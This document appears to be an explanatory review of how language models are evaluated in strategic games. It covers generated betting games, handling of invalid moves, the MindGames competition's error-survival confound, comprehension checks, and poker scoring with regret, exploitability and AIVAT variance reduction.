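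- More than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals.
- The rules contain a branch that can never happen.

Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed, or about one in six. But testing with random play can't show whether a game gives skilled players interesting decisions. A game that is fair between random players may still favour one seat when both play well, so swapping seats is still necessary.

To choose 50 games from the 2,000, the researchers scored each on six preliminary measures of complexity and put the measures on the same scale. They then repeatedly added the game least like any already chosen. The resulting set is varied but has more unusual games than a random sample would, so a model's average over the 50 games is not an estimate of its average over everything the generator can produce.

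### A generated game: seed 4643

Seed 4643 uses eight cards: the 10, Jack, Queen and King of clubs and hearts. The players, Alice and Bob, start with ten chips each, put three into the pot and receive three cards. Some hands give their owner a secret position, which lets them see one of the opponent's cards. Alice, for example, receives the position of Sentinel if she has three clubs.

In the first betting round, players can bet as many chips as they have. If both still have more than three chips, they play a second round with one-chip bets. Before that round, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Both players then draw a card, and whoever has more chips gets another peek, with ties settled by a coin flip. After the betting, a pair in either hand starts a round in which both players secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff and exchange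 chips depending on the combination. If Alice has a King, each player may also swap a random card with the other.

The higher total wins the pot. Each card is worth its rank, from 10 for a 10 to 13 for a King, but each King loses three points and a pair of Jacks gains three. A King is therefore worth the same as a 10, and a pair of Jacks (25 points) beats a pair of Queens (24). A model that relied on its knowledge of poker would overvalue its Kings.

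Players also benefit from counting cards carefully. Only two cards remain after the deal, so the draw before the second betting round empties the deck. Each player then holds four cards and can work out that the opponent has the other four. Paying to peek just before the draw therefore reveals only what the player will soon learn for free, and the chip leader's later peek is useless. A player who thinks one step ahead will notice this, but the generator's checks don't detect it because they test only whether a phase occurs, not whether it affects play.

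### Five measures of complexity

Shadarevian and colleagues describe each of the 50 games along five axes. They estimate all five from simulations without language models, so the scores don't depend on how the models performed.

| Axis | What it measures | How the researchers estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations players can face | Count the distinct situations in 3,000 random deals and take the logarithm |
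| Temporal contingency | How much the best move depends on later play and unseen cards | Replay each legal move under many possible futures and see how often the comparison between moves changes |
| Opponent dependence | How much the comparison between moves depends on the opponent | Average over the cards and the player's later choices, then vary the opponent |
| Information | How much players gain by planning around their own cards | Compare a search program that uses its hand with one that ignores it when imagining possible deals |
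| Precision | How much a small mistake costs | Compare the best move with nearby ones, such as a slightly larger or smaller bet |

The researchers chose the simulated players by testing 200 random strategies against completely random play and keeping the better half. Even these are weak players, so opponent dependence measures how much a move's value varies across mostly poor opponents. The value may vary by a different amount across good ones.

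Temporal contingency turned out to matter most. To measure it, the software replays every legal move in a situation under the same 360 futures, each combining a way of playing on, an opponent and an arrangement of the unseen cards. It then splits the variation in results into three parts:

V_total = V_move + V_luck + V_interaction.

The first part comes from some moves being better on average, and the second from some futures being better whatever the player does. The third, V_interaction, measures how much the difference between moves varies from one future to another. It is zero if betting always earns two chips more than checking, and large if betting earns two more in half the futures and two fewer in the other half. Temporal contingency is the average of V_interaction / V_total over the decisions in the game.

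The name "temporal contingency" is slightly misleading, as Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge. A game in which a player makes a single guess about a hidden coin, winning a chip if right and losing one if wrong, gets the maximum score even though there is nothing to plan. A high score can therefore reflect hidden information as well as a need to think ahead.

### Why harder games separate models more

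The gap between the best and worst of the twelve models was 3.3 chips per game across all 50 games. On the eight hardest games it was 5.6 chips, 1.7 times as large. The researchers ranked the games' difficulty by a weighted combination of the five axes, mainly temporal contingency and state space. They chose the weights using the models' results, which could exaggerate the effect by favouring games where the models happened to differ. But when they picked the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, without using any results, the gap was still 5.2 chips.

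The size of the gap on the hardest games depends heavily on how "hard" is defined. With equal weight on all five axes, the gap on the eight hardest games was only 3.85 chips. Precision and opponent dependence are often higher in small games, where models differ less.

Chips are also an imperfect unit, because some games have larger stakes than others. If a designer doubled every ante, bet and payment in a game, the gap in chips would double even if the models played as before. Shadarevian and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each game's results by the standard deviation of its payoffs under random play. The gap on the hardest games was then 1.35 times the overall gap, down from 1.7 times in chips, because the hard games have larger swings in chips. Dividing instead by the spread of the models' actual results lowered the ratio to 1.12. That is probably too low, because differences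 in skill increase this spread, so dividing by it removes some of those differences.

Llama 3.3 70B was far behind the other models and accounts for much of the gap, but the distance between the best model and the second-worst also grew, from about 1.3 chips to 2.7 before any correction for stakes. The results of the six best models overlap in the hard games, so their order is unclear.

### What a new game does not rule out

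A model can't have memorised the solution to a newly generated game, but it can still use what it knows about bluffing, probability or betting. Shadarevian and colleagues consider this transfer of strategic knowledge part of what they want to measure, which makes sense if the goal is to learn how well a model will handle an unfamiliar negotiation or market. A tester who wants to compare how models reason from scratch would need games that resemble nothing in the training data, and such games may not exist.

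The researchers checked whether models were simply recognising poker. If so, the models' ranking should have appeared most clearly in the games closest to Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two small research games. After accounting for the five axes, the researchers found no such pattern.

A more serious threat is that a company could train a model on thousands of games from the generator. The model would then be familiar with the modules and typical rules even if every test used a new seed. SmolLM3-3B improved after 2,000 examples, which suggests that such training could raise scores considerably. A tester could detect this by comparing results on the usual games with results on games made from unreleased modules.

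### Finding and measuring errors

Generated games can contain errors that nobody notices during play. The researchers and eight language model auditors compared all 50 rulebooks with the software and found wording problems in 34. They found no bugs in the engine, but later checks found one that had affected about 1% of matches. Most of the wording problems were omissions, such as not mentioning that an auction prize lets the winner see a random card. According to the rulebooks for 12 games, players would pay for hidden actions at the end, but the software took the chips immediately and let the opponent see the change.

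Later checks included a program that compared claims in the rulebooks with what the engine did. The researchers also asked a model from another family to rebuild each game from its rulebook alone, then compared the two versions. To test this method, they added errors to ten games. The rebuild caught 66 of 68 harmful changes and raised no alarms over harmless ones. On the original 50 games it raised 82 alarms, most of them caused by mistakes in the rebuild, so people still had to examine each one.

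Both players read the same faulty rules and played both seats, so the errors gave neither an automatic advantage. They could still have favoured models that guessed how the software worked. Removing the affected games changed no rating by more than 0.28 chips, but it also removed the game features that the errors accompanied. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore gave models the same decisions with only the wording corrected. Correcting the rule about hidden costs changed no model's decisions in the 12 games, while a clearer description of an auction changed one model's bids.

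They then replayed the two games with the engine bug and two auction games in full, using corrected rules and software. No model moved by more than one place in the ranking, and the largest change in strength was 0.13 chips per game. They also replayed 542 matches across all 34 games with revised rulebooks. Models made the same decisions as before 84% to 94% of the time, slightly less often than they repeat themselves on identical prompts. One of the seven pairings, GPT-5.4 against GPT-6 Astra, changed significantly. The corrections may have caused this, but the companies may also have changed the models since the tournament.

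## Checking that players can follow the game before scoring them

A model can lose a game without making a bad strategic decision. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 troops among three battlefields each round, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. A model that sends 21 troops may have misread the limit or added wrongly. One that answers "seven each to A and B, the rest to C" has a legal plan that the software can't read. A model that thinks it is ahead when it is behind has lost track of the score. A win rate counts losses from these errors the same as losses to a better strategy.

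In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 62.1% of errors were replies that the software couldn't turn into an action, and 37.9% were illegal moves. Some models chose an illegal move even when a list of legal moves was already in the conversation.

Models can also make more errors when they have to keep track of the board themselves. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, 2.7% of attempts ended in invalid or missing moves when the software sent an updated board after every turn, compared with 27.6% when models saw the board only once. But the two versions also had different instructions, so the researchers ran a test that kept the instructions the same and removed the board updates and related commands. They used positions that the two strongest models had solved before. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 41.7% of these attempts, compared with 48.3% when it had the updates and 20.0% in the original version without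 them. GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern. The prompt and feedback therefore probably caused much of the apparent failure to track the board.

### What the software does with an invalid move

The software has to do something when a player gives an invalid answer, and each option adds something different to the score.

| Rule | What happens next | What the score then also measures |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The player answers again | Ability to correct an error after a particular error message |
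| Random legal move | Play continues with a move nobody chose | Luck, and how much a random move costs in that game |
| Default move | Play continues with a fixed move | How good the default happens to be |
| Forfeit | The player loses or leaves the game | Reliability over the whole game |

Suppose a player gives an invalid answer 5% of the time in a nine-round game. If one invalid answer loses the game, the player forfeits 37% of its games (1 − 0.95⁹). If it gets one retry per round, and retries fail independently at the same rate, it forfeits about 2% (1 − (1 − 0.05²)⁹).

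In practice, a model that fails once may be likely to fail again. In the xiangqi test, a player loses after more than three illegal moves in a row. Four of the twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, recovered from at least 88% of their rejected moves. Without board updates, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from fewer than 5% of theirs. If the player in the example failed 95% of its retries, it would still forfeit about 35% of its games.

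For small models, a record of the failed move can itself cause repetition. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. If π(a | C) is the probability that a model plays the failed move a after reading the text C, the benefit of recording the failure is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + record of the failure).

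G should be positive, because a model that reads about a failure should be less likely to repeat it. The average G was −1.38 per token (a token is a short piece of text), so each token of the failed move became about four times as likely on average. Nearly all of this increase came from having the move's text in the conversation rather than from the message about the failure. The effect appeared for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost. It was clear in four of the eight models, and Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite.

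In Gumaan's tests, telling a model not to repeat a rejected move had no effect on repetition. Deleting the failed attempt and asking again led to the most repetition, since a model that always picks its most likely answer will give the same answer to the same prompt. Describing the error without naming the move eliminated most of the repetition on average. The tests didn't include frontier models, which may respond differently, but testers should still report what their retry messages contain.

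Substituting a random legal move, as the strict parser of Alrashed and colleagues does, keeps the game going but mixes random moves into the model's play.

Leaving invalid answers out of the score also gives too much weight to easy decisions, where more of the answers are valid. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the dice game Ludo, Qwen-2.5-7B chose illegal moves about 40% of the time, but it made no errors in positions where it only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving one already on the board.

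### The MindGames competition

The MindGames competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, used a different rule for invalid answers in each of its four games. *MINDGAMES* (2026), written by the competition's organisers and participating teams, covers 944 agents from 76 teams, which played 29,571 games. Of these, 25,307 were in an open online stage and 4,264 in a final stage with frozen agents and new ratings. One division allowed any model, while the other, called Efficient, allowed only open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters.

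The games were Colonel Blotto, a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, Codenames with two teams of two, and Secret Mafia. Secret Mafia works like Werewolf, and its six players include two mafia members, a doctor who can protect someone, and a detective.

| Game | Rule for invalid answers | Games with an error, open stage | Games with an error, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The software plays "cooperate" | 0% | 0% |
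| Colonel Blotto | Two invalid answers in a row lose the game | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue loses at once; other invalid answers may only skip a turn | 85.4% | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Two invalid votes in a row remove the player; the software corrects invalid doctor and detective actions | 77.9% | 50.3% |

The error rates aren't a fair comparison of how hard the games are to follow, because the rules differ in strictness. The errors also have different causes. In the final stage, 89.6% of the Colonel Blotto failures were answers in an unreadable format. Every recorded error in Codenames was an illegal clue, such as one that contained a word on the board. The STARS team's agent wrote code to filter out bad clues, but it still gave an illegal one in 17 of its 69 games.

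The cause is less clear in Secret Mafia. *MINDGAMES* attributes the errors to agents acting on outdated information about the game, and in 45 cases an agent did try to protect a player who was already out. But the paper also classifies 79.7% of the game's failures as unreadable answers. Some of these agents may have known who was still alive but used the wrong format.

### Winning through other players' errors

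RLGaming's agent came first in the Efficient division of Secret Mafia. It won 95 of its 130 games (73.1%) and made an error in only 4. Another player made an error in 129 of the games, and in 61 of those another player forfeited. In Secret Mafia as a whole, matches that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12. An agent that gives valid answers can therefore rise in the ranking without being good at deception or at detecting it. The organisers call this the error-survival confound.

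The counts don't show how much RLGaming gained this way. In the other 68 games with another player's error, no other player forfeited, and the software had often only corrected an invalid doctor or detective action. Even if all 61 forfeits led to wins, the agent won at least 34 games without one. It is also unclear how many games ended because of a forfeit. Under the competition's rules, play continues after the software removes a player, but forfeits are described in the error counts as ending the game.

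Some of the players who erred were probably RLGaming's own partners. The published tables call them opponents, but the Codenames figures are consistent only if that term includes an agent's partner. The five ranked Efficient agents caused errors in 43 games and witnessed other players' errors 129 times. That is exactly three witnesses per error, which matches the three other players in each agent's game, one of them its partner. A partner's illegal clue makes the agent lose the game rather than win it. An agent that never errs still benefits from other players' errors on average, because it has two opponents who might err and only one partner.

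A few faulty agents can also affect many results. The Order of the Phoenix team's agent erred in 111 of its 132 Secret Mafia games and forfeited 43. The division ranked seven agents and each game seats six, so this agent was probably in most of the games that RLGaming played. The overall error rate for Secret Mafia doesn't show how concentrated the errors were. About half of all games were free of errors, but each of the top five Efficient agents had only one such game.

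### When ratings and rewards disagree

The competition ranked agents with TrueSkill, which changes a rating according to how surprising each result is, while total reward adds up wins and losses. In Secret Mafia, many Efficient agents had positive ratings but a total reward near zero, while agents in the unrestricted division had higher rewards and lower ratings. *MINDGAMES* attributes this partly to error survival, since an agent can gain rating points when other players fail. It also notes that agents matched with equally strong opponents should win about as often as they lose.

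In this competition, it is hard to separate how well agents survive errors from the effects of the competition's design. The two divisions had different pools of opponents, so their ratings aren't directly comparable. Every agent also starts with a rating of 25, so an agent can lose rating points and still finish with a positive rating. Odyssean's agent, for example, finished third in the Efficient division with a rating of 18.4 after winning 46.2% of its games.

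Win rates and ratings diverge more clearly within that division. The Order of the Phoenix agent won 13.6% of its games and had a rating of 6.1, while Vito-1.0 won 32.9% and had a rating of 5.4. The uncertainty in both ratings is much larger than the gap between them, so their order means little. But a reader who saw only the ratings would think the two agents were about equally successful.

### Two warning signs, and what they miss

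The organisers suggest checking two numbers before treating a ranking as evidence of strategic skill:

- the share of games with an error, which should not exceed roughly 30%
- the median point at which failed games end, which should not fall below half the expected length

If a game fails both checks, as Secret Mafia does, the organisers recommend interpreting its ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures. Codenames has too many errors, but its failed games last for a larger part of the expected length, so the organisers treat its ranking as a mixture of strategy and error avoidance. The thresholds are plausible, but the organisers chose them after seeing these four games, so they may not fit other games as well.

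A low average error rate can also hide a serious problem with one agent's score. Colonel Blotto's error rate was only 8.5%, and its top three Efficient agents met just six forfeits in 446 games. The fourth, Corleone's agent, won about 73 of its 183 games (39.9%), but 71 of those wins were forfeits by Odyssean's agent, which gave invalid answers in 77 of its 79 games. Corleone's agent won only about 2 of the 112 games without an error, so its win rate mostly reflects how often it played Odyssean's agent.

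In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the software replaces every invalid decision with "cooperate", so the reported error rate is zero whatever the agents do. An agent that never produced a readable decision would appear to cooperate in every round, and a tester might conclude that it was generous or naive. It would score nothing against two players who always defect. If the default were "defect", the same agent would look treacherous. The organisers consider the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking one of the two easiest to interpret, and they acknowledge that the default partly explains the lack of errors. The logs keep the original text of invalid answers, so a researcher could count the substitutions before measuring cooperation.

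For later tests, the organisers released a fixed set of their better agents with low error rates. A new agent plays 198 games against them, and the results list its rating, its own errors and the other players' errors. This reduces the effect of other players' failures but doesn't remove it. In Secret Mafia, the reference agents had forfeited between 0% and 9% of their games.

### Testing comprehension directly

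A legal answer doesn't prove that a player understands the game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, use what they call a validity gate, which means testing whether a model can follow a game before interpreting its choices. Their game simulates a race between companies that develop AI. In each round, a company can develop safely and make 1 unit of progress, or unsafely and make 1.5 units with a higher immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in the lead wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything it has earned, with probability

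q = p_max × (number of unsafe rounds ÷ number of rounds).

The researchers set p_max at 10%, 60% or 90%. A company with three safe rounds and two unsafe ones has made 6 units of progress. If it wins with p_max at 90%, it has a 36% chance of losing everything.

The researchers wrote 41 questions about the game and collected 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
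| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state | 37.0% |
| Work out the next state | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

If the researchers had tested only the rules, the model would have seemed to understand the game almost perfectly. Its mistakes were partly arithmetic, since accuracy rose from 52.1% to 75.6% when the prompt included the result of a calculation. Formatting doesn't explain the mistakes. Only 32.1% of the answers had the required format, but the researchers' parser could find a value in every answer, and they scored content separately from format.

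During a race, the prompt gives players the current state, so a model doesn't have to reconstruct it from memory, but it still has to work out where its choice will lead. A larger limitation is that the audit covers only Qwen, a small model. The paper's main comparison with human players uses seven other models, including GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 5, and Qwen's answers don't show whether those models can follow the race.

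### The same game in different words

A model that understands a game should usually make similar choices when only the wording changes. Pham and colleagues tested this by adding a card that listed the immediate payoff, progress and risk for each combination of moves. The share of unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, but this is weak evidence of a change because each condition had only 30 races and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Only 3.3% of first-round choices differed. Most of the divergence came later, as each choice affected the situations that followed.

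The researchers also told the story of the race in eight ways and replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The model's choices differed from those in a plain version of the game in six of the stories when P meant safe, but in none when Q meant safe. The largest difference was 34.0 percentage points in full races and 16.7 points when the researchers gave the model fixed situations, because small differences can accumulate over a full race.

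This result has two weaknesses. The researchers switched the letters between repetitions instead of testing both versions with the same random seeds, so the letters may not explain the whole difference. The model also failed its comprehension test, with 12.5% accuracy at updating the game state and 17.2% at final scoring. Pham and colleagues therefore interpret its choices only as responses to the prompt. Someone who skipped the test might have described the same choices as a preference for safety.

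They also mark a whole race as contaminated if the software has to replace even one unreadable answer with a substitute move, because that move changes every later state. Excluding these races keeps substitutions out of the results, but the remaining races may be unusually short and their players unusually reliable, because longer games give players more chances to make an error.

### A checklist before scoring strategy

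1. Choose the rule for invalid answers before the test. Publish the number of retries, the error message and any substitute move with the scores.
2. Run a program that always gives unreadable answers. If it looks cooperative or wins games, change the rule or report the problem.
3. Ask every model that will receive a score about the rules, the current state, the next state and the final result. Let the software calculate the correct answers, and ask each question in more than one wording.
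4. Count original errors before any correction, separately for each model and type of decision. Distinguish unreadable answers from illegal moves, and save the full replies.
5. Report each player's own errors and forfeits, then those of its partners and opponents separately.
6. Recalculate the results without the games that contained errors, and again without the least reliable player. If the ranking changes, publish both versions and check whether the remaining games are shorter or easier.
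7. Check the share of games with an error and how early failed games end. Treat 30% and half the expected length as warning signs, and investigate individual players even when the averages look good.
8. Change the names, the order of the options and the story while keeping the payoffs the same. Test the same situations as well as full games.
9. If a player fails these checks, report how reliably it follows the game, and don't interpret its moves as strategy, cooperation or deception.

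## Scoring strategic play when luck and hidden cards matter

A model that can follow a game may still play it badly. Its winnings may not show this, because a weak player with good cards can beat a strong one. A tester therefore needs a standard for good play and a way to separate skill from luck. The usual standards are perfect play, a fixed strong opponent, and the best possible reply to an opponent whose strategy the tester knows. A player can do well by one standard and poorly by another.

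### Value, regret and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, let u(σ, τ) be the number of chips a player wins on average with strategy σ against an opponent's strategy τ. The equilibrium value v is the player's average winnings when both players use equilibrium strategies. An equilibrium strategy wins at least v on average against every opponent, which is why game theorists treat it as perfect play.

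Regret measures a single decision. If Q(s, a) is the player's average result after choosing move a in situation s, with both sides at equilibrium from then on, the regret is

regret(s, a) = (highest Q(s, a′) over all legal moves a′) − Q(s, a).

Exploitability measures a whole strategy. It is how far the player falls below v against an opponent who knows the strategy and replies as well as possible:

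exploitability(σ) = v − (lowest u(σ, τ) over all opposing strategies τ).

An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, but a strategy can have zero regret at every decision and still be exploitable, as in Kuhn poker.

### Kuhn poker worked through

In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip, receives a Jack, Queen or King, and may bet one more chip. Most decisions are easy. Nobody should fold a King or call a bet with a Jack. After a check, the second player should always bet with a King but never with a Queen, because only an opponent holding the King would call.

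Suppose the first player always checks at the start. The two frequencies left to choose are b, how often the second player bluffs with the Jack, and c, how often the first player calls a bet with the Queen. The six deals are equally likely.

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | 1 − 2b + 3bc |
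| Queen | King | −1 − c |
| King | Jack | 1 + b |
| King | Queen | 1 |

The average over the six deals is

(3bc − b − c)/6.

The first player gains by calling more often if b is above 1/3 and less often if b is below 1/3, so only b = 1/3 leaves nothing to gain from a change. The same argument for the second player gives c = 1/3, and putting both values into the formula gives −1/18.

If the first player opens with a bet, the second player folds the Jack, calls with the King, and calls with the Queen one time in three. The first player then can't gain by betting instead of checking. The first player has other equilibrium strategies, some of which include opening bets with the Jack and King, but all have the same value.

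If the second player never bluffs but otherwise plays the equilibrium, a first player who knows this folds the Queen to every bet. The first player also bets the King immediately, since a second player holding the Jack will no longer bluff after a check. The first player then averages −1 chip with the Jack, 0 with the Queen and 7/6 with the King, or +1/18 overall. The second player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of winning the 1/18 expected at equilibrium, so never bluffing has an exploitability of 1/9. Always bluffing is worse, at 2/9, because the first player can call with every Queen.

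An equilibrium opponent doesn't punish either mistake. When c is one third, the formula gives −1/18 whatever b is, so a player who never bluffs earns the equilibrium value and has zero regret at every decision. A tester who used only this opponent could not tell that player from a perfect one. The equilibrium opponent also loses 1/18 to a player from whom it could have won 1/18. Matching the equilibrium value therefore doesn't show that a model is hard to exploit or that it can exploit others.

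### How many hands a comparison needs

Most poker research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player has two private cards, both share up to five cards on the table, and a player can bet up to their whole stack. Researchers measure results in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets.

If s is the standard deviation of the result of one hand, and d is the average difference per hand that the tester wants to detect, the number of hands needed is roughly

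n = (1.96 s / d)².

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports a match of 150,000 hands that one poker program won by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. If the 4.1 is one standard error, the standard deviation per hand, s, is about 16 big blinds (0.041 × √150,000). *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) describes a match in which the program Libratus beat human professionals by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands, at 99.98% significance, which implies a similar s of about 14.

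According to Provost and colleagues, strong professionals win around 5 bb/100, or 0.05 big blinds per hand. To detect that edge, a tester needs about (1.96 × 16 / 0.05)² ≈ 393,000 hands. Detecting an edge of 1 bb/100 takes 9.8 million. These figures are optimistic, because a player with exactly the stated edge has only about an even chance of producing a clear result in that many hands. An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many. Comparing two models by having each play a third player, rather than each other, also roughly doubles the number of hands needed, because both matches add luck to the comparison.

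Li and colleagues quote $0.07 to $0.30 per hand for one language model agent, so 393,000 hands would cost between about $28,000 and $118,000. Watching the results and stopping once one player is clearly ahead can save money, but in their simulation of a leaderboard it produced a false winner 61% of the time when there was no real difference. A tester can avoid this by fixing the number of hands in advance or by using a confidence sequence, a wider margin of error that stays valid however often the tester checks it.

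### Swapping seats and subtracting luck

One way to reduce the effect of luck is to deal the same cards twice and have the players swap seats, as Shadarevian and colleagues did in their tournament. If both players play the cards identically, the results of the two deals cancel out.

Some luck remains even when two models replay a deal with their hands and seats swapped. Suppose model A has the Jack in the second seat of Kuhn poker and model B has the King. B checks, A bluffs, B calls, and A loses two chips. After the swap, B has the Jack and doesn't bluff, so A wins one chip. A is one chip behind over the two deals, but its bluff may have been correct and lost only because B had the King. Swapping also requires players that don't remember the first deal, since they would otherwise know both hands.

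AIVAT (short for action-informed value assessment tool) goes further by estimating how lucky each event was and subtracting the estimate. At every random event, such as a deal, the tester adds a correction:

corrected result = result + Σ (average estimated value over all possible outcomes − estimated value of the actual outcome).

In Kuhn poker at equilibrium, the first player's Jack is worth −1 chip, the Queen −1/3 and the King 7/6, for an average of −1/18. The King is worth 11/9 more than the average card, so if the first player wins one chip with it, the corrected result is 1 − 11/9 = −2/9. The Jack is worth 17/18 less than average, so if the first player loses one chip with it, the corrected result is −1 + 17/18 = −1/18, which is the equilibrium value. A full calculation would also correct for the opponent's card.

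The corrections average zero even if the estimated values are poor, so they don't favour either player. Poor estimates remove less luck. The average is zero only if the tester knows the true probabilities and chooses the estimates without looking at the hand to be corrected. Li and colleagues note that adjusting the estimates afterwards can make a chance result look significant.

If the tester knows one player's strategy, AIVAT can also correct for that player's random choices and hidden cards. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains that the other players couldn't see the hidden cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever those cards were. The tester can therefore average over all the hands the player might have held.

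Provost and colleagues say that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to a third, and so the number of hands needed to about a tenth. Li and colleagues found that it cut the variance by a median factor of 54 in 71,439 hands played by 15 language model agents. The 393,000 hands in the example would fall to about 39,000 by the first estimate and 7,300 by the second. The size of the reduction depends on the players and on how strict a guarantee the tester wants. With an approximate confidence sequence, uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones to reach a margin of one big blind. With a stricter sequence designed to be valid at any sample size, they needed only 1.37 times as many.

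### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to test language models against a fixed opponent, GTO Wizard AI. GTO stands for "game theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play. The program learned to approximate an equilibrium by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself. It beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, in a 150,000-hand match.

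Each language model played 5,000 hands, with both players starting every hand with 200 big blinds. The models received the state of the game as text and had no calculators or other tools. These are some of the results, in bb/100:

| Player | Chips won | Adjusted for luck | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
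| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| A program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead in chips against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. Three corrections turn GPT-5.4's profit into a loss. Averaging over all the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held lowers the result from +29.05 to +5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for good cards and 13.77 for favourable choices by the opponent leaves −17.84.

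The program that always folds is a useful baseline because it isn't designed to win. GPT-4 lost about twice as much as that program, and Grok 4's result was too close to the program's to tell the two apart.

The order of the best models is also unclear. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 are 1.8 bb/100 apart, and given their measured standard errors, each would need to play about 136,000 hands to shrink the margin of error to that gap. At the prices Provost and colleagues paid, this would cost about $80,000.

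Some of the losses came from misreading cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by treating cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. Other losses came from predictable play. In one common situation before the shared cards appear, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold.

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. An expected value mistake is a move that loses chips against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is making an equilibrium move too often or too rarely, such as never bluffing with the Jack. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark detects only expected value mistakes. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably also highly exploitable because they vary their play so little, but they didn't measure exploitability.

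Later results against the same opponent are better. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports −13.2 ± 2.5 bb/100 for GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt and −5.7 ± 2.1 with a scaffold. The scaffold's code describes the situation, retrieves relevant advice written by experienced players, and limits the model to reasonable moves. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from −20.4 to −8.0 with the same scaffold. The advice includes tables of which opening hands to play and how often, so the higher scores partly measure the experts' knowledge. But the expert rules alone didn't produce a strong player either, so the models also contributed.

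GPT-6 Astra ranks first in the more recent poker ratings by Plomecka and colleagues, but those ratings compare language models with one another and don't measure how close any model is to perfect play.

### Playing against an exact equilibrium

GTO Wizard AI only approximates an equilibrium, because no-limit hold'em is too large to solve. In smaller games, models can be compared with an exact equilibrium. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their 50 generated betting games, 26 of them exactly and one with a negligible error. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies. Each model played both seats, so a perfect player would average zero.

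The five frontier models averaged −0.004 chips per deal, and the three weakest lost 0.88. The 95% interval for the frontier result runs from −0.24 to +0.28, so these matches alone can't rule out a loss of up to about a quarter of a chip per deal.

Regret is a more precise measure because it doesn't depend on how the cards fall. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated it for 66,306 decisions from the main tournament, in 24 of the solved games. GPT-6 Astra made 99.1% of its decisions without regret. For the frontier models as a group, the share fell from 98% in the easiest third of the games to 93% in the hardest, and for the weakest models it fell from 89% to 69%. The figures for hard games are less certain because only 2 of the 16 hardest games were small enough to score. The share of decisions made without regret also doesn't measure the size of the mistakes, and one bad call for a whole stack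 can lose more than many small errors.

A model can have zero regret and still choose between equally good moves at the wrong frequencies. To test this, the researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium requires a random choice. No model randomised as the equilibrium requires. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all ten times in 91% of these situations.

Models would lose surprisingly little by being this predictable in these games. An opponent who knew a model's habits and replied perfectly could win about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 from the top models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. But the calculation assumes that the model plays the equilibrium everywhere else, so its full exploitability could be higher. Losses could also be larger in other games, as shown by the Kuhn poker player who never bluffs.

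### Playing against a known opponent

To measure how well a model exploits a weakness, a tester can give it an opponent with a fixed strategy and calculate the best reply. Shadarevian and colleagues did this for five solved games in their matches against fixed programs, which three language models had written. They scored each model's efficiency, both with the program's strategy in the prompt and without it:

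efficiency = (model's result − worst possible result) / (best possible result − worst possible result).

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to luck in the deals. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could read the strategy, they exploited it almost fully. Llama did no better when it could read the strategy, although its margin of error is wide.

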